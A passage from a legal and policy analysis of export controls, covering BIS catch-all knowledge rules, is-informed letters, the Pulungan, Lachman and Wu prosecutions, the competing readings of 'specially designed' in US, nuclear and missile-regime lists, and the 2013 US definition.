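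BIS received eighteen comments on the proposal, nine of them from associations. According to the Federal Register's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006), the most common opinion was that BIS was changing the substance of the definition of “knowledge”. Several commenters predicted that few firms, if any, would use the safe harbour, and some thought that applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster. BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006, conceding that it would neither clarify the public's duties nor make the regulations more effective.

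It would be too simple to blame the commenters for the vagueness that remains.

The safe harbour would have given small firms certainty, but only by having officials review each doubtful sale, as they already do when a firm applies for a licence. BIS's guidance, advice lines and training courses make the test easier to apply, but the seller still has to make the judgment.

### Letters from the government

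A government can reduce the uncertainty by telling firms what it knows. In guidance from July 2024, BIS (2024) described four kinds of notice it sends to companies and universities about parties not on its public blacklists.

| Notice | What BIS tells the recipient | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Certain foreign firms have shipped goods to destinations or users of concern | Check any dealings with them for red flags, and resolve those it finds |
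| Project Guardian request | BIS is looking out for a certain buyer, or for enquiries about a certain item | Refuse or suspend the order and contact BIS |
| Red flag letter | A customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before | Resolve the red flag before filling another order |
| Is-informed letter | Stated transactions need a licence | Apply for a licence, or do not proceed |

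The first three give the recipient information and leave the decision to it, but they make it much harder for the recipient to deny knowledge later. If a firm goes ahead despite a red flag that BIS has pointed out and the firm cannot explain, BIS will treat this as an aggravating factor in any penalty. A firm that helps with a Project Guardian request earns credit, even in a later, unrelated case. WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024), a law firm's analysis, argues that even a supplier-list letter is a red flag, so the recipient must investigate companies it might otherwise have had no reason to doubt. BIS itself asks recipients only to determine whether red flags are present.

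An is-informed letter creates a legal duty. Under section 744.2 (eCFR, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*), only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, a senior Commerce Department official, can give such a notice or direct someone else to give it. The official may do so by telephone or in person, but must follow up with a signed letter within two working days. The notice must be based on an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a forbidden nuclear activity, and that risk can be far lower than a high probability. BIS might reasonably find a 5% chance of helping to build a bomb unacceptable, although a seller with the same estimate would not have knowledge.

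According to 2024 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), each letter specifies the items or activities that need a licence, BIS's policy for reviewing applications, and how to apply. Nine sections of Part 744 give BIS the power to send these letters. Under the BIS rule that introduces those sections, an exporter whose goods are already on their way when the notice arrives must stop the shipment until it has a licence. A firm that ships anyway faces the same penalties as for any other unlicensed export, even if it believed the buyer was harmless.

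BIS can also impose the same requirement by amending the regulations, which it must do in public. An individual letter goes only to the firm concerned, and nothing in section 744.2 or the 2024 guidance requires BIS to publish it. Secrecy helps the government because the letter may draw on intelligence, and publishing it would alert the buyer, as a blacklist does. Publication may also reveal the recipient's customers to its competitors. The June 2026 restriction on two AI models came in such a letter to their developer, Anthropic.

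An exporter that receives a letter can follow an instruction instead of guessing about the buyer, though it may be unable to check whether the government's suspicion is sound. The letter gives no guidance to sellers who have not seen it. They cannot treat the lack of a letter as approval, because under section 744.2 the absence of a notice does not excuse anyone who has knowledge. But a rival that knows nothing about the buyer may lawfully make the sale that the recipient has had to suspend.

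### United States v. Pulungan

An American appeals court considered a case in which the government tried to punish a man based on an official decision he had never seen. In 2007 Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen, tried to buy 100 Leupold Mark 4 CQ/T riflescopes in the United States and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. According to the trial court (Western District of Wisconsin, 2008), the first person he approached refused to help, and the second was a local law enforcement agent who reported him to the FBI.

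The case arose under the military export law that the State Department administers. Its control list covers riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications" and does not name any models. An official testified that the department had decided the Leupold scope met this description, but he would not say what the specifications were or why the scope met them. The prosecution did not produce the decision. The judge then told the jury to treat the point as settled. The jury convicted Pulungan, and he received 48 months in prison.

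The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction in June 2009. Chief Judge Easterbrook (2009), in *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan*, accepted that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the regulations designate as military goods. But the regulation designated only scopes made to military specifications, and no regulation stated the department's view that this model was one of them. Easterbrook compared keeping such a decision in a desk drawer until a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian regimes. The government had to prove that the scope met the description, using the special procedures for classified evidence if necessary.

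Pulungan won on a different ground, that the government had not proved he knew the scopes needed a licence. Both sides agreed that the crime required this knowledge. The department had told Leupold in 2003 that the scopes needed a licence, but prosecutors did not claim that Pulungan knew about that reply.

The prosecutors relied instead on Pulungan's behaviour. He had lied to associates about the quantity and destination, and he was willing to pay $1,000 for scopes that shops sold for $700. Judge Easterbrook agreed that his emails and notes showed he thought the shipment was illegal, but Pulungan had been thinking of an American arms embargo on Indonesia that had ended in 2005. That mistaken belief did not prove that he knew about the licence requirement.

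The remaining evidence was a printout from a retailer's website stating that the retailer could not export the scope. Easterbrook pointed out that shops limit their sales territories for many reasons, and that Amazon then shipped a certain chocolate bar only within the United States. The trial court had described the statement as coming from the manufacturer's website. A warning from the manufacturer, Leupold, might have been slightly better evidence, since Leupold did know about the licence requirement, but a reader still would not have learned from it why export was impossible.

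Crowell & Moring's *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly* (2009), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the case may have "opened the door a crack" to court review of unpublished decisions. The opening is narrow because the court's criticism of secret decisions was not essential to the result. The court reversed the conviction even while assuming that the scope was a military item. The government had also conceded that "willfully" required knowledge of the law, and Easterbrook left open whether that concession was correct.

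An is-informed letter avoids much of the problem in *Pulungan*, because the government sends it to the person it means to bind. A recipient who ships anyway can hardly claim ignorance of the licence requirement. Prosecutors charging a seller who had never seen the letter would need other evidence of what that seller knew. Easterbrook's complaint about undisclosed reasons still applies, since a firm can receive a clear order without learning why the government thinks its customer is dangerous.

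### What licensing and enforcement figures show

The government's 2019 refusal rate of just over 1% covers listed and unlisted items together, so it does not measure refusals under catch-alls alone. BIS made a more useful count for its 2004 proposal, finding in its licensing database 149 businesses that had applied in 2003 for licences they needed only because of what they knew about the end use or end user. Of these, 43 were clearly not small businesses, which left up to 106 that were. The real number of small businesses was probably lower, because BIS kept every firm whose size it could not establish.

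These figures suggest that small firms did use the system, and that the system was small. They count applicants, not the applications BIS received or refused. In fiscal year 2003 BIS also reported 21 criminal convictions, 34 settlements and three orders removing export privileges. Those totals cover all export violations, including sales of listed items and breaches of embargoes. One of the most significant cases in BIS's *2013 Report on Foreign Policy-Based Export Controls* (2013) is that of Michael Todd, who received 46 months in prison over aircraft parts for Iran. The embargo on Iran made that trade illegal, so his conviction is not evidence that catch-alls work.

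In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and to settle with BIS over exports to China. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) puts the total penalties at $140 million and reports that the BIS settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability. The article regards this as an escalation because BIS did not confine itself to actual knowledge. The customer was a Chinese military university on the Entity List that had bought under another name. The case therefore concerns whether the seller knew who its customer was, while a catch-all based on end use also depends on what the customer will do with the goods.

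Even complete figures would not show how many dangerous shipments catch-alls prevent. Licensing statistics omit sales that firms give up because they are worried about the buyer, and nobody records whether those buyers were dangerous. The statistics also omit shipments by sellers that notice nothing wrong. If BIS refused five catch-all applications in a year, the figures would be the same whether the controls had deterred a hundred other dangerous buyers or missed them.

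Approvals are also hard to interpret. BIS cautioned in its 2013 report that the values on its licences may differ from the value of actual shipments, because an exporter may not ship everything the licence allows. A refusal stops one legal sale, but the buyer may soon find another seller.

Trade data can reveal some of the failures. BIS began sending supplier-list letters in March 2024 after commercial datasets indicated that foreign firms were diverting goods to Russia. The goods fell under 50 customs categories that BIS had listed with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom because Russia wanted such goods for its weapons programmes. The letters are good evidence that sellers' knowledge had not been enough to stop the trade. They do not establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other shipments the data missed or how many sellers had already turned such buyers away.

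### Different decisions and lost sales

Two governments can disagree about whether the same buyer of an unlisted pump is suspect. Within the EU, the suspicion trigger varies between member states, and each national authority decides which exporters to notify. A company generally applies for a licence in the country where it is established, so a buyer turned down by a German firm could try a French one.

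Under the EU regulation, a member state that requires a licence under the general catch-all must give the other member states and the Commission the relevant information, in particular about the items and end users, unless it considers this inappropriate because of the nature of the transaction or the sensitivity of the information. The other member states must give the information "due consideration", but they do not have to impose the same requirement.

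The rules are stricter once a member state has refused a licence. Before another member state approves an essentially identical transaction, it must consult the state that refused. It may still approve the sale, but must then explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission. This procedure covers both listed and unlisted items. But if the German firm abandons the sale before Germany formally refuses a licence, France has no refusal to consult Germany about, and the outcome depends on whether Germany shared its original notice.

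Surveillance tools have an additional procedure. When one member state decides to require a licence, the others have 30 working days to review the decision, or up to 60 in exceptional cases. The Commission publishes a warning to all exporters only if every member state agrees that essentially identical transactions should need a licence. The warning lists the items and, where appropriate, the destinations.

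Refusing an export licence is less effective if a seller outside the EU will supply the same item. Governments call this undercutting, and the regulation's preamble cites it as a reason to keep some licensing data confidential. Suppliers elsewhere could use the data to find customers whom EU states had turned away. Confidentiality protects exporters but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the controls work.

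The supplier regimes try to limit undercutting among their members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group expect a member to consult the state that refused before approving an essentially identical sale of a listed item. Commitments on unlisted items are looser. The Australia Group, for example, encourages members to exchange information about catch-all refusals. Wassenaar members only report certain refusals to one another.

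The objection about lost sales is strongest when many countries make the item and only one government has concerns about the buyer. The Ohio firm would then lose the order if it received an is-informed letter, and the buyer would perhaps be delayed by a few weeks. The objection is weaker when there are only a few makers and their governments share what they know, as they might for a specialised furnace. Getting those governments to use the powers they already have is harder. In October 2012, nine years after the Missile Technology Control Regime adopted its catch-all, the United States was still pressing the other members to apply such controls effectively. The members agreed to an American proposal for improving the controls and began to update the regime's handbook for licensing and enforcement officers.

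## Competing readings of "specially designed" and "especially designed or prepared"

A catch-all control requires the seller to judge the buyer, whereas under a design clause the seller has to know what "specially designed" means. For decades, officials of the same government interpreted the phrase differently. The 1988 US control list used it more than 100 times without defining it. A general definition took effect only in October 2013, according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014).

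### Four readings and one glass scale

Much of the evidence about the older readings comes from *United States v. Lachman*, a prosecution over a control panel that an American company sent to India in 1988. The trial judge (Woodlock 2003) reviewed affidavits and testimony from more than a dozen current and former officials, who between them had read "specially designed" in four ways.

Some held that a component is specially designed for a listed machine only if it has no other use. Nicholas Maddage, a former chief of the Commerce Department's licensing office, wrote that a part that could work with both controlled and uncontrolled equipment was not specially designed, even if its maker intended it for controlled equipment.

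Others asked what the designer had intended. William Clements, who directed the department's office of technology and policy analysis, testified that this was a central question for his staff. People who read the phrase this way usually also require that the item be able to serve the intended purpose.

According to William Root, a former State Department official who had negotiated in CoCom, exporters commonly looked for a special feature responsible for the performance that put the machine on the control list. They did not count features that merely contributed to that performance.

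On the widest reading, an item qualifies if it can work with the listed machine. Surendra Dhir, who ran the Commerce Department's technical centre for capital goods, came close to this reading when he testified that a panel's inherent capability to run a listed press was reason enough to control the panel. Elsewhere in his testimony, he seemed to treat design intent as relevant too.

Suppose the list that covers the Alder 80, the imaginary milling machine with a repeatability of 0.8 micrometres, also covers its "specially designed components". The builder develops a glass scale for the machine, a strip with fine markings that a sensor reads to find the table's position. The machine could not achieve that repeatability without those markings. The scale also fits laboratory microscopes, and the builder sells some to microscope makers.

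The scale needs no licence if only exclusive use counts, because it also works in microscopes. It needs one under the other three tests. It meets the intent test because the builder developed it for the Alder 80, and the distinctive-property test because its fine markings give the machine the accuracy that got the machine listed. It meets the capability test because it works in the machine.

If a microscope company had developed an identical scale and the builder of the Alder 80 had found it in a catalogue, a test based on intent would leave that scale uncontrolled, even though nobody examining the two scales could tell them apart. A splash cover that fits only the Alder 80 would be controlled under a test of exclusive use, but not under a test of whether the part contributes to the machine's accuracy.

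| Component | Exclusive use | Designer's intent | Distinctive property | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale developed for the Alder 80 that also fits microscopes | No licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Identical scale developed for microscopes | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Splash cover that fits only the Alder 80 | Licence | Licence | No licence | Licence |

Exclusive use is not simply the narrowest reading, because it controls a crude part like the splash cover that nobody else wants, even though it frees a sophisticated part that has a second market. It also makes an item's status depend on whether other people use it. If a microscope maker finds a use for the scale ten years later, the scale stops being specially designed, although it has not changed.

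The capability reading, by contrast, covers too much. A standard bolt works in the Alder 80, so an exporter of bolts would need a licence, and the word "designed" would add nothing. Woodlock concluded that the phrase's history ruled this reading out and that the government had in effect conceded the point.

### "Especially designed or prepared" in nuclear trade

Nuclear suppliers work with a similar clause in Article III.2 of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the article, parties may supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons, for peaceful purposes, only under safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The same condition applies to equipment and materials "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233.

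The "especially designed or prepared" clause allows a sale on the condition that the buyer accepts nuclear inspections. If suppliers read the clause too broadly, ordinary factories end up with inspectors, but too narrow a reading could let a country outside the treaty buy an enrichment plant that no inspector may enter.

The treaty does not define the phrase. Fifteen supplier states, some of which had not yet joined the treaty, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on what the phrase covered. The group was named after its chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee's *History* gives a second, commercial aim of agreeing on conditions that would keep competition fair. Otherwise, a supplier that read the phrase strictly would have lost orders to one that read it loosely.

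In 1972 the members agreed on two memoranda. Memorandum A covers nuclear material, and Memorandum B covers the equipment and other materials. Exporters call the two the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. A buyer in a country outside the treaty must not divert the nuclear material involved to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards, and may re-export only on similar terms. The committee is informal and its decisions do not bind members, who carry them out through their own export laws.

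The treaty does not explain why it adds "prepared" to "designed", but the reason may be that the clause covers materials as well as equipment. "Prepared" describes graphite and heavy water (water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen) better than "designed" does, because a plant purifies or concentrates them until they are good enough for a reactor.

"Prepared" may also cover ordinary equipment that someone has adapted. The Tarn 250, the general-purpose vacuum pump in the earlier example, was not designed for uranium enrichment. If its maker replaced the seals with ones that resist uranium hexafluoride, the pump would arguably be "prepared" for enrichment. Without that word, a supplier could avoid the clause by modifying a catalogue product.

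### From a phrase to a list of parts

An annex to the trigger list "clarifies" Memorandum B by describing the equipment in detail. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), members added detail on gas centrifuges in February 1984, to catch up with a decade of technical progress, and on reprocessing used reactor fuel in August 1985. The largest expansion of the enrichment section came in April 1994, when they added equipment for several other enrichment methods, including lasers.

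An exporter can now look up items by name, such as the thin-walled tubes that spin inside a centrifuge or the machines that break open spent fuel so that acid can dissolve it. The exporter no longer has to work out from first principles what counts as equipment for producing plutonium.

The named entries still use the phrase. In 2008 the committee added valves "especially designed or prepared" for centrifuge plants. The American version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commerce Control List*, covers reactor pressure vessels "specially designed or prepared" to contain the core. Naming the part makes the design question much easier, because few people build a vessel suited to a reactor core unintentionally. The question is harder for valves, because chemical plants may use similar ones.

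A list of named parts also goes out of date. A supplier with a new kind of enrichment machine has only the treaty's general wording to go by until the next clarification. That wording still binds the treaty's parties, which is a good reason to keep it as a fallback to the list.

For some materials, neither a name nor a design clause can separate nuclear from non-nuclear uses. Laboratories and manufacturers, for example, use the same heavy water that reactors do. In November 2025 the committee clarified that exports of deuterium and heavy water are controlled only if they are for use in a nuclear reactor. It had made a similar change for nuclear-grade graphite in 2020. Sellers of these materials therefore have to find out what the buyer will do with them, as they would under a catch-all.

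### Iraq and the dual-use list

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found a secret programme to enrich uranium, for which Iraq had bought machine tools, pumps, furnaces and special metals from abroad. Many of these were ordinary industrial products. Their makers had not designed or prepared them for nuclear work, so selling them did not trigger safeguards.

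A broader reading of the phrase would not have solved this. Food and chemical plants also use vacuum pumps, for example. To bring these pumps within Article III.2, governments would have had to treat every pump capable of nuclear use as "especially designed or prepared" and send inspectors to the food plants that bought them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group instead adopted a separate list of dual-use items in April 1992. The entries define items mainly by parameters, and governments judge each sale by its end use and the risk of diversion, without requiring safeguards at every buyer's factory. The vacuum pump entry and the broad entry on five-axis milling machines described earlier come from this list.

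The dual-use list made export controls rely less on the design clause, but control of smaller pumps such as the Tarn 250 still depends on a catch-all.

### The missile regime's three phrases

The Missile Technology Control Regime's 1991 definition of "specially designed" covers equipment, parts, components and software that, as a result of their development, have "unique properties that distinguish them for certain predetermined purposes". For example, equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. Manufacturing equipment is specially designed for making a certain type of component only if it cannot make other types.

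The general test and the examples do not fit together well. A valve could have unique properties that suit it to a missile and still be useful in a deep-sea drill. It might be specially designed for the missile under the general test alone, but the first example rules that out. Most people have followed the examples and read the definition as requiring exclusive use.

The regime also defined two wider phrases in 1991. An item is "designed or modified" for an application if its development or modification gave it properties that make it fit for that application, even if it has other uses. The regime's example is a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but can also handle corrosive fluids in industry. An item is "usable in" or "capable of" an application if it is suitable, even if nobody designed or adapted it for that purpose. The regime's example is any military-specification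 memory circuit, which could operate in a guidance system.

Having three defined phrases lets the drafters of each entry choose how much to control, and lets an exporter tell which choice they made. In the same revision, the regime changed the wording of its entry on equipment and process controls for making composite rocket nozzles from "specially designed" to "designed or modified". Entry 2B117 on the current American and British lists still says "designed or modified".

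Officials later disagreed about why the regime had switched phrases. Bruce Webb, an engineer at the Commerce Department, said that exclusive use was a new, narrower meaning of "specially designed", and that the switch was meant to keep the nozzle entry as broad as before. Root said that "specially designed" had always meant exclusive use, and that the switch was meant to broaden the entry. He produced a November 1990 letter in which the chairman of an industry advisory committee warned that "specially designed" could miss dual-use items. The letter supports his account of that worry, but it does not prove that the phrase had always meant exclusive use.

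### CoCom and the Wassenaar lists

CoCom never defined "specially designed". Minutes from 1975 record the American delegation giving an exclusive-use reading. It said the phrase meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose", and that CoCom had used it when members found it hard to specify exactly what they wanted to embargo. In 1978 the same delegation gave a reading based on distinctive properties. It said a metal-forming press could be specially designed for the aircraft industry if it had capabilities for that industry that other presses lacked, even if another industry could use it.

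The Wassenaar Arrangement took over CoCom's vocabulary and has no general definition of "specially designed" either. Its lists do define "required", which they apply to technology (the know-how for making or using an item). Technology is required only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that put the item on the list.

An American industry group had proposed this wording to the Commerce Department in 1985 as a general replacement for "specially designed", but the department accepted it only for technology. The distinctive-property reading therefore applies to the drawings of a listed machine, while each government decides how to read the "specially designed" clause for the machine's components. A British and an American exporter may get different answers about the glass scale even though their lists use the same words.

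### The control panel in Lachman

The facts of *Lachman* are well suited to distinguishing the readings. Hot isostatic presses densify carbon composites for rocket parts. In 1988 the United States controlled presses with a chamber at least five inches across, along with "specially designed" components, accessories and controls for those presses. Walter Lachman, Maurice Subilia and two companies had agreed in 1985 to supply the Indian government with an 18-inch press and a control panel. In January 1987 the parties changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no licence.

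On the same day Subilia, the president of one of the companies, signed a letter promising that the equipment would have spare capacity for later expansion to a larger vessel. According to the prosecution's evidence, he told his engineers to base the panel on one for 20-inch presses. The panel could control five heating zones, but the small press had only two, and a switch turned off the other three. The companies shipped the press and panel in April 1988 without a licence. Three years later their engineers connected the panel to a larger press they had ordered from a Swiss manufacturer. The larger press needed no American licence.

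The panel could run the small press, so it needed no licence under an exclusive-use reading. Under each of the other three readings, it needed one if the jury believed the prosecution. Subilia's letter was evidence of intent, the three extra zone controllers were a distinctive feature with no purpose on the small press, and the panel eventually ran a large press.

Woodlock told the jury that an item was specially designed for a listed press if its designers intended controlling such a press to be one of its uses, and if it could do so effectively when shipped. The jury convicted all the defendants, who then obtained the 1975 CoCom minutes from a trial in Germany, and affidavits from former officials who had understood the phrase to mean exclusive use. One of these officials, Richard Sheil, had given exporters that definition at a seminar in San Diego in March 1988, a month before the shipment.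 In *US v. Walter Lachman* (2008), a later opinion in the case, the appeals court described the note from 1975 as perhaps the defendants' strongest evidence.

The government eventually conceded that some licensing officers had used the exclusive-use reading. It argued that they had applied it mainly to electronics, where the number of harmless uses grew quickly, and had used a broader reading for capital goods such as presses. That policy is reasonable, but it does little to settle this case, because a control panel for a press is electronic equipment made for a capital good.

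After years of such submissions, Woodlock set the verdict aside in 2003. He now thought his instruction had been "fundamentally wrong", because the phrase had no settled meaning in that entry. The Commerce Department could reasonably have chosen either exclusive use or a test of distinctive properties, but it had never done so. He had no doubt that the defendants had set out to exploit the imprecise rules, and he called their conduct reprehensible, but he did not think that made it a crime.

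The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, reinstated the convictions in *United States v. Lachman* in October 2004. Writing for the court, Dyk (2004) began with dictionary definitions of "special". The word can mean having some distinguishing quality or relating to a single thing, so the definitions supported both the prosecution and the defence.

Dyk therefore turned to the purpose of the export statute, which was to protect national security without unduly restricting trade. If exclusive use were the test, an engineer could avoid control by giving a dangerous item a second, harmless use, and the panel with its switch was an example. He concluded that an item is specially designed for a listed product if someone intentionally created it for use with that product and it can in fact be used that way. An item that could work with the product only in theory is not controlled. This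 test is close to the instruction that Woodlock had given and then rejected.

The defendants had four arguments for exclusive use, and Dyk rejected all of them:

- They said the phrase was a technical term of art. He found that they had shown only how some people interpreted the law, which is different from a technical meaning within an industry.
- They relied on what Commerce Department officials had understood. He held that private and informal views do not determine what a published regulation means.
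- They relied on CoCom usage. The CoCom list had no definition, and the minutes were not public. Even after the defendants obtained the 1975 minutes, the government insisted that they remain classified.
- They relied on the missile regime's definition, which was public. The Commerce Department had copied it into American regulations with the label "MTCR context", which suggested that it did not apply elsewhere, and it dated from three years after the shipment.

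Dyk's argument from purpose is strong against an exclusive-use test, and the statute's concern for trade counts against a test of mere capability. His argument does not settle whether the test should be intent or a distinctive property, because either would have covered the panel and stopped the evasion. The court chose intent. Its test would control the Alder 80's splash cover but not the microscope company's glass scale, although the scale would be more useful to a missile plant.

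The First Circuit sent the case back for a decision on whether to hold a new trial. According to Export Law Blog, Subilia, Lachman and one of the companies were sentenced in November 2005, more than seventeen years after the panel was shipped to India.

### The phase shifters in Wu

Nine years after *Lachman*, the same court considered "specifically designed", a phrase in the State Department's list of military goods. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. In June 2006 it twice exported phase shifters, chips that adjust the timing of a radio wave. The list covered parts "specifically designed or modified for use with" certain military electronics, except those in normal commercial use.

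Government departments disagreed about these chips. In February 2002 the Commerce Department classified them as dual-use. In August 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer orally that they belonged under the State Department's military controls, but never published that advice. In December 2007, eighteen months after the exports, the State Department decided that one of the two models was on its list. It never formally decided about the other, but certified to the trial court that the list covered it.

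The trial judge told the jury not to question the State Department's determinations. On appeal, Lynch (2013), in *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu*, held that this instruction took away a question the jury had to decide. The prosecution had to prove that the chips met the description on the list when they were exported, regardless of what Wu and Wei believed or what an official later decided. It could have tried to prove that with evidence about how the manufacturer had designed the chips and whether they were in normal commercial use. Because the departments had disagreed, the court could not assume that a jury would have been convinced, so it threw out the two convictions over the phase shifters.

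Most of the other convictions stood, including those involving converters between analogue and digital signals. The Commerce Department's list controlled converters rated to work from minus 55 to 125 degrees Celsius. The trial judge had given the jury a similar faulty instruction about these, but Lynch found it made no difference, because anyone could compare the manufacturer's rating with the published entry, and Wu and Wei had not disputed the ratings.

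The two rulings show how much a parameter simplifies enforcement. The same court reached opposite results for the same defendants after very similar errors in the instructions, because a data sheet was enough to show that the converters were controlled, while the status of the phase shifters depended on evidence about their design and use. By then the State Department had proposed replacing the general wording with a list of specific items, apparently including phase shifters. Prosecutors would then not have to prove the chips' design history in new cases, though the list could not help with exports that had already happened.

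Lynch did not choose among the four readings. She treated the designer's purpose as one fact for the jury, but the exception for parts in normal commercial use had much the same effect as an exclusive-use reading has elsewhere. A chip that began as a radar component could leave the list once ordinary manufacturers used it in mobile phones.

### The vagueness argument

In both cases the defendants also argued that a court could not punish anyone under such a phrase, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws that are too vague. In its fullest form, as Woodlock accepted it, the argument runs as follows:

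1. A criminal law must tell people what it forbids and must limit officials' freedom to decide whom to punish.
2. "Specially designed" had several reasonable readings, which gave opposite answers about the same item.
3. The government had not publicly chosen one of them, and its own officials used different ones.
4. An exporter therefore could not know whether an item needed a licence, and officials could settle the matter after the shipment.

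American courts require fair notice, but they demand less precision from economic regulation than from laws that restrict free speech, because businesses can consult the rules and hire lawyers. Lynch accepted that an ordinary person might not see a phase shifter as military, but Wu advertised himself as an expert on export compliance and sought out military customers. Woodlock also held exporters to the standard of experienced business people, but he had difficulty applying it because experienced people in the export trade had no shared understanding of the phrase.

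Dyk responded to the competing readings by arguing that a law is not vague merely because it needs interpretation, and that a lawyer in 1988 could have worked out the right reading from the statute's purpose. Lynch added that a rule is vague when it is unclear what fact the prosecution must prove, and that a fact can be hard to prove even when the rule is clear. She compared the disagreement over the phase shifters to two police officers measuring the same shotgun barrel and getting different lengths.

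Her comparison works better for *Wu* than for *Lachman*. The police officers in her comparison agree that length is the relevant fact, but officials in *Lachman* disagreed about whether the prosecution had to prove that the panel had no other use or only that its designers had intended it for a large press. Because they disagreed about which fact counts, the reply depends on Dyk's claim that the statute's purpose settled the question. That claim is plausible for the choice between exclusive use and intent, the only choice that affected the panel, but it would be weaker for the splash cover.

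Dyk held that the officials' conflicting statements did not matter, because only formal, public interpretations could mislead an exporter in a legally relevant way. Otherwise, every trial might become a dispute over what someone had said at a seminar, and people planning to break the law could attend and ask questions to get answers that would help them later. The rule is sensible for courts but hard on an honest exporter who heard Sheil speak in San Diego and believed him.

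The judges in both appeals answered that an exporter in doubt could have asked the government. Woodlock had already found that answer inadequate. The Commerce Department's advisory opinions were confidential and did not bind the department, so other firms could learn nothing from one firm's answer, and officials could in effect make the law one item at a time. He is right about the general problem, but it is a weak excuse for these defendants. They built the panel to run a press that they knew they could not ship without a licence, and they never asked about the panel.

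To convict, the juries also had to find that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, so an honest mistake about the phrase was a defence. Lynch pointed to warnings from Chitron's suppliers that the phase shifters were on the military list, and to repeated attempts to hide that the goods were going to China. Woodlock thought this protection meant little if the law had no definite content for anyone to know. The knowledge requirement does keep most honest exporters out of prison, but BIS can impose civil fines without proving that the exporter knew of the licence requirement.

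Only the objection to decisions made after the shipment succeeded. Lynch rejected it as an argument that the list was void but accepted much of it under the right to a jury trial, holding that the State Department could not settle in 2007 whether an export in 2006 had been a crime. Under a design clause, prosecutors may therefore need evidence about choices a manufacturer made years earlier, even when, as in *Wu*, the defendant only bought and resold the part.

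## The 2013 United States definition of "specially designed"

Until October 2013, an American firm that designed a simple bracket for a fighter aircraft usually had to treat the bracket as a military item. The State Department's U.S. Munitions List covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for military equipment, no matter how little they affected the equipment's performance, so the bracket came under the same licensing law as the fighter. Prosecutors relied on wording of this kind in *Wu*.

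President Obama ordered a review of the export control system in August 2009. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), officials wanted reform because they thought the old rules gave foreign manufacturers a reason to leave American parts out of their products, made it harder for American forces to operate with allies, and took staff time away from riskier sales. Under the new plan, the Munitions List would name the items that gave the United States a critical military advantage, and most other military parts would move to the Commerce Department, whose licensing rules are more flexible.

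Listing every controlled part by name would have removed the need to ask whether a part was "specially designed", but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2012) expected that to take many years. Most of the Commerce list comes from the supplier regimes, which would have had to approve the changes. When BIS asked the public whether it could list components individually, it received four comments, two of which stressed the difficulties. Dropping the phrase without such a list would have accidentally ended controls on many military parts as responsibility for them moved between departments. The agencies therefore kept "specially designed" and set out to define it.

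Firms had been using their own definitions of "specially designed". Some applied the missile regime's exclusive-use definition to everything they sold, others only to missile items. Some extended a State Department decision about one product to a whole product line. Many treated a part as controlled if it had been changed even slightly for a controlled product. Several commenters told BIS that the phrase had a natural meaning that everyone understood. BIS answered that firms in the same industry were reading it very differently, which put the more cautious ones at a disadvantage.

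### Two drafts and a final rule

BIS proposed its first definition on 15 July 2011. One of its nine objectives was to spare exporters from having to investigate the original designer's intentions or work out a part's main market. The agencies settled on a structure they called catch and release, in which a broad first paragraph catches nearly everything that might matter and a second paragraph releases what does not. They had found it easier to describe what "specially designed" should exclude than what it should include.

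BIS published a second draft on 19 June 2012, and the State Department published a parallel version for the Munitions List. BIS received 31 comments and the State Department received 28. Most of those who wrote to BIS thought the second draft was much better than the first, but BIS still changed it considerably in response to their objections.

The 2012 draft caught a part if it was "necessary" for a listed product "to function as designed". Commenters asked whether this included a military vehicle's airbags and anti-lock brakes, since the vehicle can drive without them. BIS dropped the necessity test and caught every part "for use in or with" a listed product. The new wording was much broader, and BIS relied on the releases to exclude the parts it did not want to control.

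BIS also broadened the releases. The draft released a part with a civilian equivalent only if the two had the same form and fit, while the final rule also accepts changes in form made only to fit the part to a different machine. In response to comments, BIS also released parts that officials had cleared in the past. It extended the releases to software, which the draft would have controlled without any release.

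BIS rejected other requests. One commenter wanted exclusive use to be the test for every entry, but BIS thought that standard too weak to protect national security. Two others submitted the 1975 CoCom minutes that had featured in *Lachman*, but BIS gave the minutes no weight because CoCom had ceased to exist in 1994. BIS also declined to try the definition on the newly transferred military items before applying it to the rest of the list.

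The two departments issued their final rules together on 16 April 2013, and both rules took effect on 15 October. The State Department first proposed a 45-day transition for items changing departments, but extended it to 180 days after eight commenters said 45 days was too short, according to its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013).

### What paragraph (a) catches

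The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition applies only when a list entry contains the words "specially designed". The exporter must then go through paragraph (a), which has two tests, and paragraph (b), which contains the releases.

The first test applies to any item. An item meets it if, "as a result of development", it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function described in the entry. Development covers every stage before serial production, from design research to testing prototypes.

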